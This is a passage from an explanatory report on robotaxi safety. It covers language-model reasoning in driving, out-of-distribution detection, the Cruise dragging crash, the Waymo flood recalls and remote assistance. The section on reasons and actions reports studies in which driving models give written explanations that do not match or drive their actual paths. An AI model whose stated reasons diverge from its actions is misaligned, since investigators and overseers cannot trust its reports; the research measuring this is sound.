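The results don't show a clear advantage for language models. Poutine, a model that writes out its reasoning before it proposes a path, scored highest among the methods that Xu and colleagues describe, with 7.99. But two planners without a language model scored 7.78 and 7.72, while the other language-based entries scored 7.74 and 7.56. A small network that maps camera images directly to a path scored 7.54. Poutine's developers had also trained it to maximise this score, which may explain its lead as much as its reasoning does.

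Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, ran a more controlled comparison. The team comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi developer Motional. Their dataset contains 20,000 clips of difficult driving from several US cities, with notes on where things are, why the driver acted as she did, and what would probably have happened if she had done something else. Their test is also open-loop, with the surrounding traffic replaying its recorded movements. The score is

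$$\text{score}=s_{\text{coll}}\,s_{\text{road}}\,(0.3\,s_{\text{prog}}+0.2\,s_{\text{comf}}+0.5\,s_{\text{human}})$$

The terms outside the bracket measure whether the car avoids causing a collision and stays on the drivable surface, so failing either one lowers the whole score. The terms inside reward progress, comfort and resemblance to the human driver.

The team trained the same model on the same clips, first with the recorded paths alone and then with the notes as well. Adding the notes raised the score from 65.0 to 73.1. About half of the gain came from the two safety terms, and most of the rest came from driving more like the human driver. The model wrote no reasoning during the test.

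In another version, the model did write out its reasoning before choosing a path. It scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar model that did not, and took about 8.5 times as long. The explanations therefore seem to have helped in training but not in driving. If that holds more widely, it favours a design like Waymo's, in which large models pass on their knowledge before the car sets out.

### Tests in which the car's choices count

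NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model that writes a short explanation, such as "moving right to avoid construction barriers", and then produces a path that takes the explanation into account. NVIDIA trained it partly on 700,000 video segments labelled with driving decisions and their causes. People and AI models wrote the labels and could cite only causes from the two seconds before each decision, so that an explanation would not rely on something the driver could not yet have known.

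*Alpamayo-R1* reports a gain of up to 12% in planning accuracy on hard cases in an open-loop test. The model proposed six paths for the next six seconds, and researchers measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path. The average distance was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 for a version trained without explanations. The gain was about 5% on more ordinary driving, which fits the idea that explanations help most in unusual scenes. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from training on explanations or from writing them while driving, but the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that the training may account for most of it.

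NVIDIA then ran a closed-loop test, in which the model drove in a simulator built from real recordings, in 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The simulated camera view changed as the car moved, but other vehicles and pedestrians kept to their recorded paths and could not react to the car. For example, a driver who would have braked for the car in reality kept driving in the simulator.

The car left the road in 11% of scenarios, down from 17%, and came dangerously close to someone in 3%, down from 4%. NVIDIA advertises these as reductions of 35% and 25%. The first reduction looks real, though the margins of error, two or three percentage points, nearly overlap. The second is a difference of less than one scenario in 75, which is smaller than the margins of error. When NVIDIA left out the close encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was practically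 the same with and without explanations. NVIDIA also drove the model through city streets in a test car without a human taking over. This shows that the software runs in a real car, but a demonstration drive can't measure how often it fails.

CARLA is a driving simulator in which software controls the other traffic and each action the car takes changes what happens next. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used it in *SteerVLA* to test a system of two models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes the image from a single front camera and writes an instruction, for example to slow down sharply and keep slightly to the right. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the instruction into a path. The system's driving score is the share of the route it completes, multiplied by penalties for traffic offences and crashes.

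Across 220 scenarios, SteerVLA scored 90.7, compared with 85.9 for the best earlier system. Its lead was larger on a subset of rare scenarios, such as an accident blocking the lane, at 8.0 points rather than 4.8. A version with the same two-model structure but less detailed instructions scored 88.8, so both the structure and the detail of the instructions seem to help. This is the best evidence here that language can improve driving when each decision affects what the car faces next, but it comes from simulated towns.

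These tests also cover social situations less than the term "long tail" suggests, so a model could do well on all of them and still drive into a funeral procession. Junctions, debris and pedestrians make up the largest shares of Waymo's dataset, work zones are a large share of nuReasoning, and SteerVLA's largest gains were around construction, accidents and blocked junctions.

### Speed and distance

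SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds to produce each decision on a single graphics processor, and Gao and colleagues had not tried to speed it up. The test required 20 decisions a second, so the simulation must have paused while the software ran. On a real street at 30 miles per hour, the car would have travelled 34 metres before its first response.

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car moving at 13 metres per second travels about 1.3 metres. According to NVIDIA, the system spends about 20 milliseconds processing the images, 9 producing the path and 70 writing the explanation. In those 70 milliseconds it can write 40 tokens (fragments of words), or about a sentence or two. Without the explanation, it would take 29 milliseconds. NVIDIA measured these times on a powerful workstation processor. The usual limit for real-time driving is about 100 milliseconds, which leaves almost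 no room for a longer explanation.

Variable delays cause trouble, as long ones do. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) calls for "deterministic, low-latency performance", meaning computing that finishes quickly and predictably. A model that writes three words about an empty road and thirty about a crash takes longer when the car has little time to react, unless its designers cap the length. Yu and colleagues list the conflict between slow reasoning and millisecond control as unresolved. Waymo runs a slow model alongside a fast one, which avoids delaying braking and steering, but the fast model has to work without the slow model's hint until it arrives.

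The other weakness Waymo admits is spatial. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the layout of a scene. When it had to give an object's coordinates, it was accurate enough only 2.4% of the time. A VLM may therefore correctly report that a van is blocking the lane ahead but be badly wrong about its distance.

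Training on driving data raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on coordinates from 0.3% to 52%. But predicting how other road users would move over five seconds, to within a metre on average, remained almost impossible for every model tested. That supports Waymo's decision to measure distances with lidar and use the VLM to interpret the scene.

### Hallucination

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) describes three ways VLMs go wrong in cars. They report objects that aren't there, miss objects that are, or refuse to process an image for no clear reason. If the VLM reports an imaginary pedestrian, the car brakes and may be hit from behind, while if it misses a real one, the car may hit them. A refusal may do little harm in a system like Waymo's, where the VLM only gives hints, but it would leave a car that depended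 on the VLM without a plan.

NVIDIA found that before the last stage of training, its own model, Alpamayo-R1, missed the barriers at a construction site and described the scene as straightforward driving behind a red car. Training with a reward for better explanations corrected this case.

A model can also give the right answer without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tests six open-source VLMs on driving scenes, with and without the image and with altered weather. The models often made confident decisions without the image, and their answers changed too little when the scene changed. They relied heavily on language priors, which are patterns in text about which things usually go together. For example, "slow down near a school" is good advice even if the model has not detected the school, so that answer can score well on an ordinary benchmark.

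That habit is most harmful in unfamiliar situations, where the usual answer is wrong. The review *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that training on language encourages the habit by rewarding expected text over accurate text. The review also says that developers keep language in the system to handle rare events, but few benchmarks test whether it works on scenes unlike the training data. The findings on open-source models may not carry over to Waymo's VLM, which has its own training and works alongside lidar and radar. But they show that a high score for answering questions about traffic is poor evidence that a model bases its answers on the street scene.

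### Reasons and actions

Written reasons appeal to engineers and regulators because they could explain why a car did what it did, but only if the reasons influence the car's path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four VLAs by editing the models' reasoning and measuring how much the path changed. They subtracted the change caused by rewording that kept the meaning, to isolate the effect of changing the meaning.

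In the AutoVLA model, rewriting the stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.20 metres on one dataset. Deleting the text moved it by 0.45 metres, so having some text mattered more than its content. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.37 metres. The newer version of NVIDIA's model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to meaning, but the strongest edit still had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

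Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car's path matched the direction given in the model's text. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on that dataset. Since edits to its text had little effect, the text probably doesn't cause the path, and both probably follow from the same view of the street. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side given in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance.

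This last result seems to conflict with NVIDIA's. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that rewarding good explanations alone lowered the agreement between reasons and actions from 0.62 to 0.53, and that adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. But NVIDIA compared the explanation with the steering and braking along the way, while Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended. A car that moves right around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may finish slightly to the left, especially on a bend. The coin-toss figure may therefore exaggerate the problem, but the editing experiments don't depend on it, and they also show a weak link between reasons and actions.

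In a further test, the researchers erased an object from the images after the model had cited it as the reason for its decision. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging. But sometimes the explanation changed while the path stayed about the same. An investigator who read only the text would think the driving decision had changed too.

Developers can train a model to give reasons that match its planned path, with some loss of accuracy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't match those paths. A training method designed to correct this produced the most consistent model, but its paths were about 5% less accurate. Until such methods mature, a crash investigator should treat a VLA's explanation as a clue and rely on the recorded sensor data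 and planned paths.

### Is the car still narrow?

Whether a robotaxi with a VLM is still narrow depends on how it can use the VLM's wider knowledge. Handling the burning vehicle in the example requires some knowledge of fire. A general-purpose model could also use that knowledge to advise on a kitchen accident or write a scene in a novel, but in the car it can only change which path the car takes.

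Waymo's newest cars have both a narrow driving system and a Gemini assistant for passengers. The assistant can answer questions about a monument on the route, change the music or request that the car pull over. But according to Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, it cannot control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. The passenger can therefore talk to a fairly general system, but the system that drives the car remains narrow.

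Adding a VLM also leaves the driving system's goal unchanged, and the system can't switch to another goal when a situation seems to require it. Its actions are as limited as before, so even if the VLM correctly identified why the removal men needed help, the car still couldn't lift their sofa.

The VLM gives a narrow driving system broader knowledge. This weakens the claim that a narrow system must fail wherever driving calls for general knowledge, since engineers can add some of that knowledge without building a machine that does everything. How much the system gains is uncertain, because fine-tuning and distillation may discard knowledge that the training scenes don't use, and the VLM's hint has to arrive in time and influence the car's path. If the VLM confidently misreads a scene, the car may also fail to detect that it needs help.

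## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and stopping

A driving system has to detect that it can't handle a scene and then respond safely. Either step can fail on its own. In April 2026, for example, a Waymo detected flood water across a road and slowed down, but then drove into it.

### Checks for unfamiliar scenes

The simplest check compares current conditions with the operating domain. The software can read the road type from the map and the hour from a clock, and estimate rain and visibility from its sensors.

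A car can pass this domain check and still meet something its model hasn't learned to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that appears in more images, if engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The domain check can catch only the Chinese sign, so researchers have developed detectors that examine the model or its inputs.

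One method uses the model's confidence. Suppose a network sorts objects into categories, and $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to category $k$ for image $x$. A basic score for unfamiliarity is

$$s(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x)$$

For the performer on stilts, the network might output 45% pedestrian, 30% cyclist and 25% road sign, which gives a score of 0.55. An ordinary pedestrian recognised with 98% confidence scores 0.02. If engineers set the threshold at 0.4, the system flags the performer but not the pedestrian. This method can miss unfamiliar objects because the probabilities must add up to one even when an object fits none of the categories. A network may therefore label an object unlike any in its training data "pedestrian" with 97% confidence.

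Another method measures distance from the training data. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. A detector can use these lists to calculate how far a new scene is from the nearest cluster of training scenes, whatever category the network chose for it.

Engineers can also compare the predictions of several models. Networks trained separately on the same recordings learn to make similar predictions for those recordings, but training doesn't force their predictions to match in other scenes. If one predicts that the performer will stop and another predicts a two-metre stride, the scene is probably unlike their training data. Matching predictions are weaker evidence that a scene is familiar, because models with the same training data can make the same mistake.

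A detector can be part of the driving model or a separate program that monitors it. According to Hodge and colleagues, a built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance depends on that of the model it is meant to check. A separate detector provides an independent assessment, though engineers often have to design it for one model.

### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar meaning

These methods are much better at detecting the stilt performer than the funeral procession. The network may recognise every car in the procession with 99% confidence, which gives a score of only 0.01. A slow line of cars at a junction is also close to thousands of training scenes.

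In the extreme case, which Hodge and colleagues call "concept shift", the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, stays the same but the correct label for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, changes. For example, drivers in some places flash their headlights to let another car go first, while drivers in other places do it to warn that they won't stop. A car trained in one place and moved to the other would detect the same flash as before, and no score calculated from the image alone could show that its meaning had changed.

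The funeral offers clues, such as the hearse and the headlights at midday, but they make up a small part of the scene. A detector that measures how far the whole scene is from the training data may rank the procession as more ordinary than a city bus with a new advertisement on its side. Marcus feared that a car might not recognise people in a parade's dense crowd, but that confusion at least tends to lower the model's confidence. Some of the worry should therefore be about a car that recognises every marcher, because it would have less reason to flag the parade as unfamiliar.

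Researchers have mostly worked on detecting unfamiliar objects. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) finds that the field concentrates on classes or concepts entirely absent from training. Even for objects, the tools are not yet mature enough for the road. Most detectors monitor models that classify a whole image, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found very few for the harder task of locating objects within an image. Hodge and colleagues add that most of the data-checking techniques they reviewed ignore how a scene develops over time. Some situations, such as a police traffic break, are hard to recognise from a single image.

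A detector could instead compare the driving system's constant forecasts of what people will do with what they actually do. If car after car follows a hearse through a red light while the cross traffic waits, the forecasts will be wrong several times in a row. This method can detect an unfamiliar custom even if the system has no representation of a funeral. But people do unexpected things on every street, so it would also raise many false alarms.

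### Forty thousand false alarms

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles and meets 40 truly novel scenes, one for every 100,000 miles. Its detector catches 99% of them and raises one false alarm per 100 miles. The fleet then gets about 40 real flags and 40,000 false ones. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{0.99\times 40}{0.99\times 40+40{,}000}\approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but the distance is realistic, because Waymo drives 4 million miles in California in about 11 days. At one false alarm per 100 miles, roughly one passenger trip in 24 would include one.

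Catching the last 1% of novel scenes would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one per 100,000 miles.

That is a severe standard for software that checks the scene many times a second. At 20 miles per hour and ten images a second, a car processes 180,000 images in 100 miles, so one false alarm in that distance is an error rate of one in 180,000 images. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers set a numerical target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. A limit of 1% per image would allow a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Engineers can require a flag to persist for a second before the car responds, which removes brief errors but delays the warning by a second.

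A detector with so many false alarms can still be useful if the car's response does little harm when nothing is wrong. When one flag in a thousand is real, responding is worthwhile if the benefit in a real case is more than about a thousand times the harm from responding to a false alarm. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds could easily meet that test, but braking hard might not, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

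Cruise's record gives some idea of the risk of unexpected braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software braked hard. NHTSA counted every stop above certain thresholds, so the total includes justified ones. It found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. Cruise recalled the software in August 2024 because it could brake unexpectedly, for instance after wrongly predicting the path of someone following closely behind.

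### Stopping, pulling over or carrying on

When a Level 4 car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this stopped state need not be the one with the lowest risk.

Cruise planned its cars' responses to malfunctions as a ladder of five "degraded states". The engineering firm Exponent reproduced it in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission:

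| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
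| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The ladder makes sense for faults in the car, where the less the car can still do, the sooner it stops. In an unfamiliar scene, however, the car may be working perfectly and able to carry out any of these manoeuvres, but lack the information to tell which one is safe.

Stopping in the lane requires the least understanding of the situation, and it usually does little harm. NHTSA reviewed cases in which Cruise's cars had become immobilised, and none had led to a crash or an injury. But the regulator concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether others can see it. A stop that would be a nuisance on a quiet street could kill someone on a railway crossing. Many cars can also stop at once, as happened with Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

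Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to drive through a scene it may have misread, and the place where it stops may be no better. AJC (2026) reported that during a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, a Waymo carrying a newspaper's videographer tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park.

Carrying on slowly gives the sensors time to collect more information, which is often enough, for example when an odd shape ahead turns out to be a tarpaulin. But it only helps if driving more slowly reduces the danger. It does when a child may step off the kerb, but a car that carries on slowly along a flooded road can still end up in deep water.

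### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

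Most of the public evidence comes from Exponent's analysis and an accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent's published text also has many redactions. Koopman, who reconstructed the crash from both documents, recommends assuming that they present events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

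The robotaxi had several warnings. Almost five seconds before it hit the woman, its forecasts showed that her path and the Nissan's might cross, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's path. A moment later she stopped in a traffic lane. The Nissan struck her, in view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the software stopped tracking her, and from then on it recognised her only intermittently. The robotaxi did not slow down, and was travelling at 19.1 miles per hour when it commanded the brakes, a quarter of a second before it hit her.

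Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. It also doubted that the robotaxi would have avoided her by reacting to the Nissan's collision. That doubt is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have prevented contact, since the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Koopman argues that a pedestrian struck in the next lane is enough reason to expect the unpredictable, and that a system shouldn't "forget" someone who was a few feet away a moment earlier. A check for surprises could have treated her disappearance as a warning.

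The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again a twentieth of a second later. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The robotaxi's estimate of the woman's position was wrong, so the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. It therefore chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

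The robotaxi was already in that lane, so it did not need to move. But the map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person.

A monitor for mechanical faults stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the movement, and one wheel began to spin. No part of the system had identified why the wheel was slipping, but the mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it came to rest three seconds later. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

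Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Stopping to investigate takes very little general knowledge, and engineers can write it as a rule. In Koopman's version, a car should not move after a collision until the system has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath the car. If it can't, it should wait for remote staff. Remote staff connected to this car within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over.

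Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged the designers to clear the road quickly. A rough calculation shows why this is a bad priority after a collision. Suppose that one such collision in 50 leaves someone trapped, and that dragging a person is only as bad as blocking a lane for a whole day. Waiting would still be better than moving for any delay shorter than about 29 minutes. Dragging a person is in fact far worse than that, so much longer delays would also be justified.

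Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated its software so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances. It estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving as much as Waymo now does in California could have such a collision once every one to nine months.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians among 1,113 reported conflicts, and records that the cars took avoiding action in all five. NHTSA closed the case after Cruise stopped operating. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit within weeks of the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation.

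### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. This appears to be the incident AJC reported, in which floodwater swept an unoccupied Waymo into a creek in San Antonio that month.

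In this case the detector worked, but the car responded wrongly. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, and its filing gives no cause. The planner may have weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, and slowed as a compromise. If so, the error resembles the forecast that fell between a cyclist's two possible paths. Slowing can be a poor choice even when the system's uncertainty is justified, because it is unnecessary if the water is shallow and not enough if it is deep.

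Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems before it had a permanent fix. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the operating domain as an interim remedy. It changed the cars' maps and added weather-related controls to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road despite the remedy. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, and that Waymo uses those alerts in its planning. The company told AJC that the alerts were only one of its inputs and that the storm had been unusually sudden.

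The videographer's car got stuck three times that afternoon, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Waymo said that one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to AJC. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then suspended service in five cities. Waymo reopened in Atlanta after a week, but in late May it was still working on further software changes for flooded roads.

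### When narrowing the domain works

Narrowing the operating domain can be a quick remedy, and it doesn't depend on the part of the software that failed. Waymo could restrict its cars within hours of the April flood, whereas teaching them to judge the depth of water may take months. Cars kept in the depot can't drive into floodwater, and cars kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if their software wouldn't recognise either hazard.

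But a weather restriction is also a detector, and it can make the same two errors: missing a hazard or stopping cars unnecessarily. It missed the flood in Atlanta because the water arrived before the alert. The suspensions that followed made the opposite error, keeping cars off many dry streets to avoid a few flooded ones. An operator can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but a company that wants to carry passengers every day can't suspend service very often.

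The method also requires the operator to get a warning before the car reaches the danger. Forecasts provide this for most storms, and road authorities can provide it for planned closures, but a burst water main can flood a street without any rain. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to that kind of flood, and the company did not answer. Operators also rarely get advance warning of unfamiliar social situations.

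## Asking a remote human for help

A robotaxi that encounters a situation nobody foresaw can pause and send a question to a remote human. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this remote assistance works and how often their vehicles need it. All seven described the procedure but would not say how often it was needed.

### From question to answer

If a removal van with its ramp down blocks a robotaxi's lane and the software can't determine whether the van is about to leave, the driving system itself sends a request to a remote human. Waymo's agents respond to whichever car requests help next, rather than watching cars for problems. Its cars sometimes send requests as a precaution, even when they could confidently proceed without an answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes an unusual road closure as a typical trigger for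 requests from Aurora's driverless trucks.

The request goes to an available agent, who at Waymo must be certified for that type of question. Zoox gives its agents the car's sensor data, including sound, and the car's planned actions. Motional's agents can use the outside cameras and sensors but can't see into the cabin.

Some questions need only a yes or no, while others concern the car's route. A Motional car stops and sends a plan, which the agent can approve or replace with another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pickup area. Waymo's requests range from checking whether the cabin is empty or clean to proposing a path round an obstacle. In the removal van example, the agent might notice a man folding up the ramp and tell the car to wait. If the man is still carrying in a wardrobe, the agent might suggest a path round the van.

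The driving system stays in control throughout. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the car usually resolves the question before the agent replies. A reply takes seconds on average, including the time the agent spends looking at the scene.

The car can also reject the advice. In a video that Waymo cites, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road had cleared, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion. If no one answers, an Aurora truck should pull off the freeway by itself, and a Waymo that loses its connection should find a place to pull over.

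### Advice and remote driving

A remote adviser gives the car a fact or a path, and the car decides how to steer, how fast to go and when to move. A remote driver steers and brakes the car directly, so any delay in the connection also delays the brakes. The two roles are harder to tell apart when an adviser proposes a path and the car follows it, because a human has then decided where the car goes, though the car can still stop on its own for a cyclist.

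Remote advice comes closest to remote driving when a human helps move a stopped car. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked from 17 miles per hour, hit a student and stopped in its lane. The student walked to the kerb. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. This still counts as advice because the car drove itself there.

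Waymo also has a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

Tesla goes further by letting its agents nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. The other six companies wrote that their staff don't drive cars remotely. Tesla's agents can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and it won't exceed 10 while they drive. Tesla says this lets a car in a bad position move at once, without waiting for someone to come and fetch it. The risk at such speeds is modest, because a car at 10 miles per hour covers only about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds.

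### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any moment, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They supported 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About half the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff deal with collisions and the police. A signal typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad.

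The 70 remote workers are only those on duty at one time. To keep that many on duty around the clock, Waymo would need about 300 people working 40 hours a week. It seems not to have published a newer figure for the number on duty, although its fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November.

One agent for every 43 cars is weak evidence that the cars seldom need help, because the ratio sets only a loose limit on the number of requests. Seventy seats provide 11,760 hours of work a week. At 30 seconds a request, that is enough time to answer 1.4 million requests, or about 3.5 per ride. The true number must be well below this because agents can't be busy every second, but the ratio is about as consistent with one request per ride as with one per car per day.

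### What the companies told Markey

The seven replies, with answers to some follow-up questions, are the basis of the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where agents work | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140; worst case 500 |
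| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 |

Markey had asked how often sessions occur and what share of them change the vehicle's plan. No company provided either number or its internal policies, and only Waymo said how many agents it has on duty. Waymo classed its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but an average can be calculated from the figures it published that day.

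In its letter, Tesla did not answer questions about frequency, latency, internal policies or incidents in which remote staff played a part. The missing answer on latency matters more for Tesla than it would for the others because Tesla is the only company whose remote staff may drive the car.

Markey's office treats latency as a danger for all seven companies. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote *driving* dangerous, but admits that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. An assistance exchange takes several seconds, usually while the car is standing still, so an extra tenth of a second to reach an agent in the Philippines hardly matters. The office's concern about licences is stronger. Waymo's agents abroad hold driving licences from the countries where they work, but someone who tells a car in Texas what it may do needs to know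 the rules in Texas. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars operate.

Motional reported that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Five weeks before Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026, a remote agent in Michigan had given a wrong answer to one of its cars beside a school bus. Waymo may not have thought Markey's question covered this case, since he asked about crashes, disengagements and near misses. The public learned of the agent's role from the NTSB on 3 March.

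### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

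NTSB investigators counted six vehicles, including the Waymo, that passed the bus during that stop, and there was no crash. Their findings are preliminary, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In the autumn violations, a software fault had caused cars to keep driving to avoid blocking the bus. This car stopped correctly and broke the law only because it then followed its remote adviser's guidance.

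The investigators have not explained the agent's mistake. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection meant the agent saw an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely cause. The agent worked at one of Waymo's US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car left, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown them.

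The office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo told Markey that its cars can reject any guidance they judge unsafe, but a car must first recognise that the guidance is unsafe. It can check a suggested path against a cyclist's position much more easily than it can check an answer about the fact it was unsure of.

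Let $q$ be the probability that the car gave to the signals being active before it asked, and $e$ the share of such questions that agents get wrong. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{No})=\frac{q\,e}{q\,e+(1-q)(1-e)}$$

With $q$ at 60% and $e$ at 1%, the result is about 1.5%, and the car will drive on. With $q$ at 99% and the same $e$, the result is 50%, and the car should stay where it is. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may simply accept the answer. Either way, a car needs strong evidence of its own to reject a false answer, and a car with such evidence has little reason to ask.

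The assurance is therefore believable for dangers the car can detect unaided, such as an approaching cyclist, but it fails when the car relies on a human for the missing fact. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car moves off near a school bus. As with the validation layer, the gain would depend on the two agents making different mistakes, and two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same one. Those questions would also need twice as many agents, and Waymo had been unable to keep up with its cars' questions three weeks earlier.

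### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

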